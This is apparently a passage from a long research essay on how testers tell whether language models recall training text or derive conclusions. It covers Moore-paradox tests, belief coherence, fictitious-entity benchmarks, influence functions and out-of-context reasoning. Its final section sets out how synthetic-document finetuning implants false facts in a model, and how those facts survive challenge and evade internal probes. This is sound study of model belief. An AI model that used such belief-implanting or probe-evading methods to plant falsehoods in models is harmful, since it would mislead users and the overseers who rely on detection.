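A speaker's words also have to fit her beliefs in a way that probabilities alone do not explain. In 1942, the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did," even though both halves could be true and saying the same of somebody else would not be odd. The usual explanation is that a person who asserts something presents herself as believing it, so the second half of the sentence contradicts what the first half implied about her and leaves the listener unsure what she is claiming.

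Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 11 open models of up to 36 billion parameters and Claude Haiku 5.5 recognise this. They wrote 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and had a character called Robin say each one and then add "but I don't believe that". The models judged whether what she said made sense. All except Haiku with its reasoning setting on judged these sentences less sensible than ordinary ones and more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do.

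The models might have learned only that "but I don't believe that" is a bad way to end a sentence. Zheng and colleagues tested for this by rewording the second half of the sentence in three versions and inserting a harmless clause in the middle in two others. None of the four model families accepted the altered sentences more often than the original, although a few individual models did.

Another test kept the sentence the same but changed the situation. A teacher asks pupils to read out the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that", which makes sense here because she is reading the sentence aloud, not asserting it. With reasoning on, the models accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often than when Robin asserted it. Acceptance rose by only 6 points for an ordinary sentence, and fell by 4 points when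 Robin added the same comment to a sentence that was not on her worksheet. With reasoning off, the changes were 40, 15 and 10 points. So most of the models took account of whether Robin was reading the sentence aloud or asserting it.

These results rule out a memorised string, but the models could still have stored a general rule about such sentences. To test this, the researchers compared each model's ratings as a speaker and as a listener. They described 12 situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had, what she believed, and whether she was asserting, reading aloud, teasing or misspeaking. As a speaker, the model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. As a listener, it saw only what she had said and rated how likely each situation was. If a model interprets people by working out what they would say, it should rate a situation as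 possible only if, as a speaker, it rated Robin as likely to say the sentence there.

Most models did not do this consistently. The share of situations that a model ruled out as a speaker but allowed as a listener ranged from 2% to 34% across the model families with reasoning off, and from 27% to 58% with reasoning on. The opposite mismatch was less common. In one situation, Robin has checked something and has good evidence that it is true, but a feeling makes her believe the opposite, as when someone on a glass walkway is convinced it will break. Most of the models predicted as speakers that she would say flatly that it was false, but answered as listeners that she might well have said "It's true, but I don't believe it."

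On Zheng and colleagues' own account, the sentence makes sense in that situation, so the listener's judgement is arguably the better one. The mismatch is evidence that the two judgements come from different processes, and the models' written reasoning suggests how the listener reached its judgement. When a sentence came without context, the models cited a rule about assertion in 70% of the reasoning texts, often naming Moore's paradox, and rejected the sentence on that basis. In none of the texts did they use Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could properly say. In the case where evidence and feeling conflict, Haiku mentioned the rule every time and rejected the sentence on that basis about half the time, although the context made it acceptable.

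Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, as the researchers acknowledge, and larger models may behave differently. Still, philosophers have discussed Moore's sentence for over 80 years, and their discussions are presumably in every model's training data. A tester who wants to know whether a model connects assertion with belief should use a less famous case, such as "I promise to cover Marta's shift, but I don't intend to."

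### Coherence as a requirement

It is debatable whether a language model ought to be coherent at all. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that doesn't apply to arational things, such as toasters. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model that has only learned to predict text is closer to the toaster. People contradict one another in its training texts, and it does its job well if it predicts what both sides say. Further training that rewards truthful answers makes the standard apply to the model, because contradictory claims cannot all be true.

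This argument depends on a view about what a model's internal states are for, which a sceptic could reject. It also makes failures hard to interpret. A model that gives contradictory answers may be failing to be truthful or correctly predicting contradictory texts, and Hofweber and colleagues see no easy way to tell which in current models.

They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. It uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible replies to the question "Is it the case that p?" Let as(p) be the total probability of replies that agree, such as "yes" and "indeed", and let ds(p) be the total for replies that disagree. The model's degree of belief is

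cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Dividing by the combined probability of agreeing and disagreeing replies excludes evasive ones. In an invented example, a model is asked whether Marta has retired. Replies that agree have a probability of 0.60, replies that disagree 0.15, and evasive replies such as "I can't discuss staff" 0.25. The model's degree of belief is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. Hofweber and colleagues call this "revealed belief", because the method fails if a model can lie. The method is also hard to apply to models that reason before they answer, since the words straight after the question are part of the reasoning.

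Suppose the same model has a degree of belief of 0.4 that Marta has not retired. The two numbers should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. One traditional objection to such beliefs is that anyone who held them would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, which philosophers call a Dutch book. The bettor would pay 80p for a ticket worth £1 if Marta has retired and 40p for a ticket worth £1 if she has not. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor loses 20p either way. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) applies tests of this kind to models' forecasts of political, economic and other events. The models answer related questions in separate conversations and then, as an easier test, in a single chat.

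Hofweber and colleagues rely instead on an argument from accuracy by the philosopher James Joyce, which does not involve betting. It measures inaccuracy by taking the distance between each degree of belief and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), squaring it, and adding up the results. The table compares the model's numbers with a coherent pair:

| Belief that she has retired, and that she has not | Inaccuracy if she has retired | Inaccuracy if she has not |
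|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth in both cases. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of degrees of belief has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth in every case, so anyone who aims at the truth has a reason to avoid incoherence.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated degrees of belief from models' internal activity and found that few were exactly coherent, but small adjustments were generally enough to make them so. Models seem to have more trouble staying coherent over time. In the strategic games that *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined, models revised their beliefs roughly as probability theory requires in the early rounds, but less closely as the games went on.

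### Why a consistent fiction passes

A model can become more coherent without learning anything about the world. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained 60 small models from scratch on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which behaved like "smaller than" and "larger than". The training texts came from simulated authors who were each consistent but disagreed with one another on some points. If a is smaller than b and b is smaller than c, then a is smaller than c, but after this training some models violated this rule in more than 15% of the cases tested. The researchers then had each model write texts from its strongest beliefs and trained it on these, mixed with some sentences from the original texts. By most measures, the models became more coherent, even though the names did not refer to anything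 and so there was no world to learn about.

Developers can train coherence between beliefs and actions in a similar way. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) worked with six small models, which often acted against their own stated probabilities and changed those probabilities when the penalties for mistakes changed. In one case, a model had to decide whether to offer support to a student who might drop out. The penalty was 100 for needless support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so the model should have offered support if it put the risk of dropout above 100/1,100, or about 9%. The researchers trained each model to keep the probability it had given before it saw the penalties, and to choose the action that followed from it. They never used the true outcomes as training targets, so the training did not reward more accurate probabilities.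 The models became substantially more coherent, including on subjects that were not in their training.

Coherence is therefore weak evidence that a model believes what it says. Suppose the planner asks a model to play along with a story in which Marta stays on the ward until 2030. A capable model would put her on the April rota, call her retirement very unlikely and decline to bet on it. Smolin and Wilder's formula would fit these answers well, with z close to 0. It would fit the answers of a careful liar, or of a model that was wrong about every patient, just as well as those of a sincere and accurate model. Giving a model new evidence or challenging its answers is more informative, because a model that is playing along may stick to the story whatever the evidence.

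The story is less of a problem if the tester only wants to know whether a model understands the retirement claim, not whether the model accepts it. To keep the story consistent, the model has to work out that a nurse who stays on the ward still needs a door pass and does not leave a vacancy. If its answers fit together across many such connections, that is some evidence that it grasps them, and the evidence is stronger if the story is new.

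A model's answers can also be coherent because the sources it was trained on agree. If the training data includes the hospital's newsletter, rota and pension list, and all three are consistent with Marta having retired, the model could recall one answer from each. Its answers would agree even if it had never inferred any of them from another.

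## Separating recall of training text from derivation

No website mentions Marta Olsen, so a model cannot have stored anything about her. But it has probably read thousands of retirement notices about other people, and it could answer some questions about her by repeating the text that followed those notices. Testers also want to know how models handle real people and published exam questions, which the training data may well contain. Controls for recall range from edits that take a few minutes to experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing.

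### Paired edits

A tester can begin by editing one notice in several ways. Rewording it without changing its meaning leaves the right answer the same, while changing a date that matters changes the right answer. The table shows the answers to expect from recall and from derivation if a model has stored the first notice below, together with the right answer to the question "Should the April 2025 rota give Marta ordinary shifts?"

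| What the notice says | Right answer | Recall predicts | Derivation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta Olsen retired in March 2025 | No | No | No |
| March 2025 was Marta Olsen's last month before retirement | No | More mistakes, because the wording is new | No |
| Marta Olsen retired in May 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Marta Olsen retired in February 2025 | No | No | No |

The notice about May is the most informative, because it also detects a model that has only linked "retired" with "no shifts". The notice about February detects a model that changes its answer whenever a date changes.

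Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used both kinds of edit on school maths problems in 11 languages. They tested three models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. These models sometimes gave the right answer without writing any reasoning, which could mean that they had worked it out internally or that they had seen the problem in training. For each model and language, the researchers took the problems that the model had solved in this way at least once in ten tries. They then changed one number in each problem so that the old answer was wrong, and separately reworded the original. These are the results in English:

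| Model size (parameters) | Old answer after a number changed, without reasoning | The same, with reasoning | Right answer after rewording, without reasoning | The same, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

Without reasoning, the models gave the old answer more often in some other languages, such as Swahili (37% to 52%). Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised some answers but worked out most.

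The share of old answers probably overstates recall, because about 10% of the edits left the right answer unchanged and a model had ten chances to give the old answer. But a model that stops giving the old answer may still be wrong, so a tester should also report how often its new answer is right.

The rewording test needs a baseline, because some of the failures after rewording may be bad luck. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten new tries, even if nobody edits the problem. A tester can check for this by asking the unedited question again.

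### Entity replacement

Replacing every name and number in a text takes more work than altering a simpler task, because the text has to stay coherent. Researchers tried the simpler alterations first. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested models on counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules, and reported lower scores than on the familiar versions. In 2024, the benchmark GSM-Symbolic put new names and numbers into 100 templates for short maths problems.

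Longer texts are harder to compare fairly. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier benchmark, CofCA, for using different texts and questions for real and invented facts. A difference in difficulty between the two sets could explain the whole gap in scores.

Their own benchmark, published in September 2026, uses the same texts for both. It starts with the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, with 12 questions on each. The researchers replaced the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers to make ten fictitious versions of each text. An AI model proposed the new names, and the researchers checked that nothing on the web already had them. Rules kept the numbers consistent. If a text mentions 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new figures must also add up. Fifteen people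 checked the work, which took about 200 hours.

One question is how many years passed between the liberation of Velanthor in 1938 and the formation of its Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949. A model could not have memorized the answer, because both events are made up.

Changing the names and numbers changes the right answer to some questions but not others. The table shows how making the text fictitious changed each model's score, in percentage points, on questions that required reasoning. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

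| Model | Right answer changes | Right answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Think | −8.1* | −3.2 |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | −7.8* | −6.0* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −7.0* | −3.3* |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −8.0* | +0.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | −6.5* | −0.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −6.6* | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −6.5* | −4.2* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.6* | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8* | −1.7 |

When the right answer changed, all nine models did worse. The largest drops, mostly around 10 points, came on questions that required an inference other than arithmetic or working with dates. These questions are the most similar to the ones about Marta. On arithmetic, the kind of problem in GSM-Symbolic, six of the nine models dropped significantly, by 4.7 to 7.2 points. So the effect seen in the earlier benchmarks persists in these models, though none of them is among the strongest of autumn 2026.

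Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 95.7% of all questions about real subjects and 92.3% of those about fictitious ones. It could not have recalled the answers about Velanthor, so it must have got most of them from the text. Familiarity still helped, since its error rate was 1.8 times as high on the fictitious texts.

### Errors that restore the recorded fact

A lower score on altered texts could mean that a model is using stored facts, or only that the new texts are harder for it. The errors help to distinguish these explanations. For example, a tester could write notices about retirements, add a rule that former staff may return as volunteers two years after they retire, and ask in which year each person can first return. One notice is about Alex Ferguson, who retired as manager of Manchester United in 2013, so the answer is 2015. In the altered version he retires in 2010, so the answer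 is 2012. A model that replies "2015" to the altered notice has probably used the 2013 date it stored in training.

She gives two models 100 notices of each kind, with these invented results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Famous people, true years | 96 right | 96 right |
| Invented people | 95 right | 86 right |
| Famous people, altered years | 84 right | 84 right |
| Errors on altered years that match the recorded year | 13 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

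The models score the same on altered years, but for different reasons. Model A can apply the rule to almost anyone, but sometimes uses a stored year instead of the one in the notice. Model B does worse whenever the content is new, and stored years explain almost none of its errors.

A few errors might match the recorded year by accident. The recorded answer for Ferguson is three years later than the right one, so to estimate how often this happens, the tester can also count how often the model answers "2009", which is three years earlier than the right one. She should ask what follows "according to the notice", because a model may otherwise reasonably correct what looks like a mistake. The question also needs many possible answers, because if she asked only whether Ferguson could return in 2013, every wrong answer would match the recorded fact.

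Tighidet and colleagues measured the same thing. They report that the real-world answer made up 1.0% to 3.2% of each model's errors on reasoning questions. Invented names might have prevented the models from retrieving the stored facts, so the researchers also tested four models on texts that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The figures were almost the same, from 1.95% to 3.22%.

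These percentages may be too low. In the test with real names, the researchers averaged the rates for each question, counting a question as zero if the model never got it wrong. They seem to have done the same in the main test. Six models each made between 41 and 80 errors on questions that only required finding a fact in the text, yet each has a rate of exactly 1.0%. Even one match in 80 errors would be 1.25%, so dividing total matches by total errors could not give 1.0%.

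Even so, stored answers can explain less than half of the extra errors. Llama 3.1 has an average rate of 3.2%. Each question has ten fictitious versions, so the model gave the real-world answer in at most 3.2% of all versions, yet it lost 6.6 points. For each of the other models, the rate is an even smaller share of the drop. Tighidet and colleagues did not identify what caused the remaining errors. Perhaps familiar names make it easier to keep track of who did what, even when the model works out the final answer from the text.

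### Accepting a conclusion because it is familiar

A model can also use stored knowledge to accept an inference that doesn't hold. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B whether a conclusion followed from a premise. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas. They then replaced the premise with one that did not support the conclusion, such as "George Bush resided in Texas". Separately, they asked each model whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown, to identify conclusions that seemed to have been in its training data.

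When the conclusion was familiar, LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to wrongly label it as following from the premise, PaLM 2.0 times and GPT-3.5 2.2 times. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias. A few of these answers may have been right, because a manual check found that 9.6% of the replacement premises did imply the conclusion.

They then replaced the names in valid inferences, which left the inferences valid. If India exports tons of rice, then India exports rice, and the same holds for any other place and food. GPT-3.5 accepted 92.3% of the valid inferences with the original names, 75.7% with placeholders such as "location X", and 55.3% with other names common in the news. Part of its original success must have come from recognising the conclusions.

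This bias would spoil the second question in the retirement set, in which the model is told that someone left a post and has to answer whether she retired. The right answer is "can't tell". If the question were about Ferguson, a biased model would answer yes because his retirement was in its training text, and a tester could mistake this for a failure to understand "left".

These three models have long since been replaced, and the evidence on newer models is mixed. A third of the questions in MemoReason cannot be answered from the text. A model that relied on memory would try to answer more of these when the subject was real than when it was fictitious. On the unanswerable reasoning questions, two of the nine models did significantly better with fictitious texts, as reliance on memory would predict, but one did significantly worse, and the other six showed no significant change.

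### Whether altered questions are simply harder

A model might do worse on an altered task because the task is harder, in which case its lower score would not be evidence that it had relied on recall. People who understand addition still find arithmetic harder in base 9 than in base 10. Even changing names could make a task harder, because a model usually has to process an invented name like "Velanthor" as several tokens, which may make the name harder to follow through a text.

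Pairing the texts removes some of these differences, because the sentences, the questions and the steps needed to answer them stay the same. MemoReason's questions with unchanged answers also help check whether the fictitious texts are much harder to read, because they use the same texts. If the texts were much harder, scores on these questions should have fallen consistently too, but they fell significantly for only three models. The comparison with questions whose answers changed is rough, because the two groups contain different questions.

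Odd names also can't fully explain the drop in scores. On questions whose answers stayed the same, changing only the numbers and dates lowered Qwen3.5 35B's score by 4.5 points. Changing only the names lowered OLMo-3 7B Instruct's score by 3.8 points.

In McKenna and colleagues' tests, all three models accepted more of the valid inferences with rare names than with common ones, the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliar names made inferences harder. GPT-3.5, for example, accepted 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. McKenna and colleagues suggest that training on a lot of text about a person or place may interfere with new inferences about it.

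As with the Potemkin benchmark, testing people would be the most direct check. If nurses who have never heard of Ferguson lose five points on the altered version, the tester should not attribute the first five points of a model's drop to recall.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

If the training data is public, a tester can search it for the question and its answer. OLMo-3's data is public, and Tighidet and colleagues used the search tool Infini-gram to count how often the names in each article appeared in it. They expected larger drops for articles with common names, because the model would have had more chances to learn about them. They found no clear relationship (the correlation was −0.10, with a margin of error that included zero). However, the average frequency of names is only a crude measure of what a model has memorised.

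A search of the training data can miss text that gives the answer in other words or another language, and most companies do not publish that data. Finding a relevant document also doesn't show whether the model used it. If a newsletter about Marta turned up in the data, the model might still have worked out its answer from the notice in the prompt.

To find out whether a document mattered, one could remove it, train the model again and compare the answers. This is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. The influence of a document x on an answer is approximately

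I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, f is the log-probability that it gives to the answer, and L is its loss on the document. The gradient ∇L describes how training on the document would change the parameters, and ∇f describes which changes would make the answer more likely. The matrix H describes how the loss over all the training data curves around the current parameters, and so how strongly the other documents hold them in place. A score of 0.7 means that giving the document its weight in training multiplies the probability of the answer by about e^0.7, or 2.

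Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They estimated the influence of 5 million training documents on answers to 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 maths questions. The maths was simple, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. They then searched for the answer in the 500 most influential documents for each question:

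| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Maths questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

Documents that influenced the answer to one maths question also tended to influence answers to others of the same type, even when the numbers differed, but this was mostly not true of factual questions. For the slope questions, the most influential documents often contained the general method, such as a short program that divides the difference in height by the difference in distance. For the 35-billion-parameter model, a document like this was among the 100 most influential for each of the 20 slope questions. We would expect this if the model derives its answers, because the method works for any two points, not just the one pair that a stored answer covers.

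Ruis and colleagues considered whether the answers were missing from the top 500 documents only because none of the 5 million contained them. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in documents that had little influence. They also tried questions that looked like the maths questions but required no reasoning, and most of the shared influence disappeared.

The method has serious limits. The 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside that sample, though Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple sums. Ranking all the training data for a single question would take about as much computation as training the model. The analysis also leaves out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and the formula relies on several approximations. In one case the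 top-ranked document had nothing to do with the question. The models could already solve these types of problem at least 80% of the time, so the results may not apply to harder ones.

A tester could use the same contrast for questions about real retirements. If a model derives its answers, documents about how retirement affects work should influence many of those answers, regardless of who retired. If it recalls them, the most influential documents for each answer should mostly be about the person in question.

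### Problems nobody has solved

A model cannot recall the answer to a problem that has never been solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of such problems, built for the research institute Epoch AI. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

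In September 2026, they reported results for five models. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra brought its total to five in further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

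One of the five dates from 1931 and concerns sets of numbers, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection has a different total. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that, for large enough sets, it can be smaller than any fraction you choose.

No proof of any of the 68 was known before August 2026, so Astra could not have recalled a complete solution. It also solved some of them in more than one way. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that its six disproofs of another conjecture contained three distinct arguments. A model reproducing a memorized proof would be more likely to give the same argument each time.

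The results are more compatible with the recall of parts of a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's point that solutions can depend on earlier work to very different degrees, from copying a published proof to combining known techniques in a new way. Some open problems need only a small, overlooked change to an existing method, and experts may take a long time to judge how much of a proof is new. But combining known methods to reach an unknown result is derivation in the sense that matters here, just as the planner derives the April rota from what she already knows about retirement.

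This protection weakens as people publish solutions. According to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Testers can leave out any conjecture that was solved before a model's training data ends.

The failures provide very little evidence about recall or derivation. Expert mathematicians, who certainly can reason, had also failed to resolve the conjectures, and writing a proof in Lean adds a great deal of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a different Erdős problem, for which an OpenAI model's proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

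The successes show that at least one current model can derive new conclusions in mathematics, which refutes the claim that language models can only repeat their training data. They do not show that the same model connects ordinary claims properly. A model that can disprove a conjecture from 1931 could still assign Marta a Tuesday night shift despite her retirement. In a proof, the definitions are exact, the computer rejects every mistake, and a model can keep trying for days. The step from Marta's retirement to the April rota is a defeasible inference that no program can check, and a model may get only one try at it.

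Outside mathematics, new questions with known answers are more practical. The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, used research problems that mathematicians had solved but never published. On seven of the ten problems in its second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade. Unpublished questions about an invented nurse take far less work to write, and they protect equally well against recall as long as the tester keeps them off the web. They work when the notice about her retirement is in the prompt. To test whether a model draws inferences from a fact it learned in training, the tester would have to put an invented fact into the training data.

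## Teaching a model a new fact and testing its consequences

A tester who trains a model on an invented claim controls everything it reads about the person concerned. Suppose she writes documents saying that Marta Olsen retired in March 2025, without mentioning a rota. Suppose also that the trained model then leaves Marta off the April rota, while a copy without this training gives her shifts. The trained model can't have recalled the answer, so it must have combined the new claim with its general knowledge of retirement.

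This test rules out recall more directly than any other behavioural test. It measures what researchers call out-of-context reasoning, which *DiscoLoop* (2026) defines as answering a question when key information is missing from the prompt but the model learned it in training. The training documents must not state the consequence being tested. If one of them mentions that somebody else has taken over Marta's shifts, a model that says so may just be repeating the document.

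### Early failures

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested a simple inference, from "A is B" to "B is A". They finetuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". After training on statements that put the description first, the model could complete a description with the right name about 97% of the time, but it almost never produced the right description when given the name. They called this failure the reversal curse. They found a similar gap with real people: GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models could make the inference when the statement was in the prompt.

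So a model trained only on sentences that begin with Marta's name may be unable to say which nurse retired in March. It may also fail to recall her when asked for a rota without a list of staff. Testers should include the names in their requests so that they don't mistake a reversal failure for a failure to understand retirement.

Knowledge editing changes a stored fact without retraining the whole model, and it ran into related problems. RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits that Roi Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, tests whether related facts change too. If a model learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, it should also accept that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods of the time did not change such facts consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues built a similar test, MQuAKE, in the same year. If a model is edited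 to say that Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister, it should also give a new answer when asked who the prime minister is married to. Two of the methods made GPT-J recall the edited fact more than 90% of the time, but it then answered fewer than 10% of the questions that depended on that fact correctly.

These results don't quite prove that the models could not draw the inferences. Their original training had taught them consequences of the old fact, such as the name of the previous prime minister's wife, and the edits may have left those in place. Using an invented nurse avoids this problem, because the model has no older facts about her.

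### Combining facts from different documents

The April rota requires one new fact and some general knowledge, but a tester can also ask a model to combine two new facts. Suppose the tester uses some documents to teach the model that Marta has retired, and others to teach it that locker 212 is hers. The tester can then ask whether the locker will still be in use in April. Researchers call this a two-hop question, because the model has to get from the locker to Marta and then from Marta to her retirement.

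In a 2024 study, Mikita Balesni and colleagues trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts and asked two-hop questions about them. When both facts were invented and came from separate documents, the models did well if they could write out their reasoning, but no better than chance if they had to answer directly. They could succeed without written reasoning if they already knew one of the facts and only the other was invented. The rota question is closest to this last case.

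Newer models also combine facts from memory much less reliably than facts in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their reasoning settings off. From memory, they correctly answered 37% to 64% of questions that combined two facts and at most 12% of those that combined four, although they knew each fact separately. When the prompt gave the facts under invented names, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions that combined up to three facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of models' internal activity in which a model often retrieves the linking item (Marta, in the locker question) but does not use it in later steps. This may explain part of the gap.

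Practice on similar questions may not help. According to *DiscoLoop*, a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues found that models could learn two-hop reasoning after extremely long training, but failed completely on questions of a kind not covered in training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested questions whose linking item appeared in no two-hop training example. A model of the standard design answered almost none of them correctly. Two of the three versions of a new design answered almost all of them correctly when trained to predict only the answers. When trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, the new design improved at first and then got worse, although it still recalled both facts. Testers should therefore check at several points in training, since a single test at the end could miss an ability the model had earlier.

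Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could infer a fact from scattered evidence when no training document stated it. They trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a number. The models could sometimes work out that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, such as what people eat there. Their performance was unreliable, especially for the smaller model and on more complex problems. For Marta, a tester could train a model on documents about her pension, her farewell lunch and the advert for her post, without saying that she retired, and then ask whether she did.

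### Implanting a claim with synthetic documents

Models normally learn a fact from many different texts, so training on one repeated sentence is a poor imitation of that process. Synthetic document finetuning comes closer by training a model on thousands of generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared it with two other methods by measuring belief depth, or how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge.

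They implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact they wrote a description of several paragraphs, which they called a universe context, of a world in which the claim is true. They then tried three ways of getting the model to accept it:

- **Prompting.** An AI model wrote 20 prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
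- **Direct editing.** A method called AlphaEdit changed the model's parameters so that, for example, it would link the best temperature for baking cakes to 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers split each description into many single-sentence edits.
- **Synthetic documents.** The researchers generated 40,000 documents per fact, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed in as many ordinary web pages, partly to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

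To measure generality, they gave the model tasks where the claim was relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked about the claim's causal implications, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs, and asked for rough estimates, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens. Another AI model judged whether each answer better fitted the false claim or the truth, skipping unclear answers.

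Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use most claims in all three settings, though both worked less well for obvious falsehoods. Direct editing mostly failed, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a claim without the rest.

Of the two successful methods, training on synthetic documents held up better when the researchers challenged the false claims. The model usually kept a claim it had learned from documents but often abandoned one it had been given in a prompt. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked for its real opinion, asked it to find the error in a text that stated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. One false claim was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, when they had rejected it. When told that it had learned something false, the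 prompted model gave the true result, but the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

Results for synthetic documents depended on how plausible the claim was. The table's last column covers a separate experiment with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers searched its internal activity for a pattern that would distinguish implanted falsehoods from both ordinary and implanted truths.

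| Class | Example of a false claim | Did it survive challenge? | Claims that the search could not distinguish from truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | All |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly | None |
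| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | None |

A simpler internal probe, trained only on statements about other subjects, classified most claims as true after either prompting or synthetic documents, so it missed the difference that the challenges revealed. The stricter search may have picked up something other than disbelief. For example, the synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" much more often than ordinary web pages do.

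High scores in the first class are weak evidence that the training worked, because the original model often treated the implanted claims as plausible already. The researchers had picked surprising real events and trained the model on the claim that they had not happened.

More reasoning did not weaken the implanted claims. Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before it answers, changed its position while reasoning at most 10% of the time, even when the researchers encouraged it to look for contradictions. The researchers suggest that models may never have learned to question what they firmly believe.

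A belief should give way to good evidence, so robustness is not always a good sign. When Slocum and colleagues had a simulated web search return a detailed account of the truth, the implanted belief weakened substantially. A false account had a comparable effect on the original model, which knew the truth. Detailed documents readily swayed the models, whether or not the documents were accurate.

The models were also insensitive to evidence during training. In one experiment, every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and designed to make models believe something false. The warning weakened the models' belief in the obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on the more plausible claims. The models could recognise the documents as false when asked, so they understood the warning but learned the claims anyway. A model can therefore reason well from a claim even if it acquired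 that claim in a way no careful person would.

### The inverse cube law

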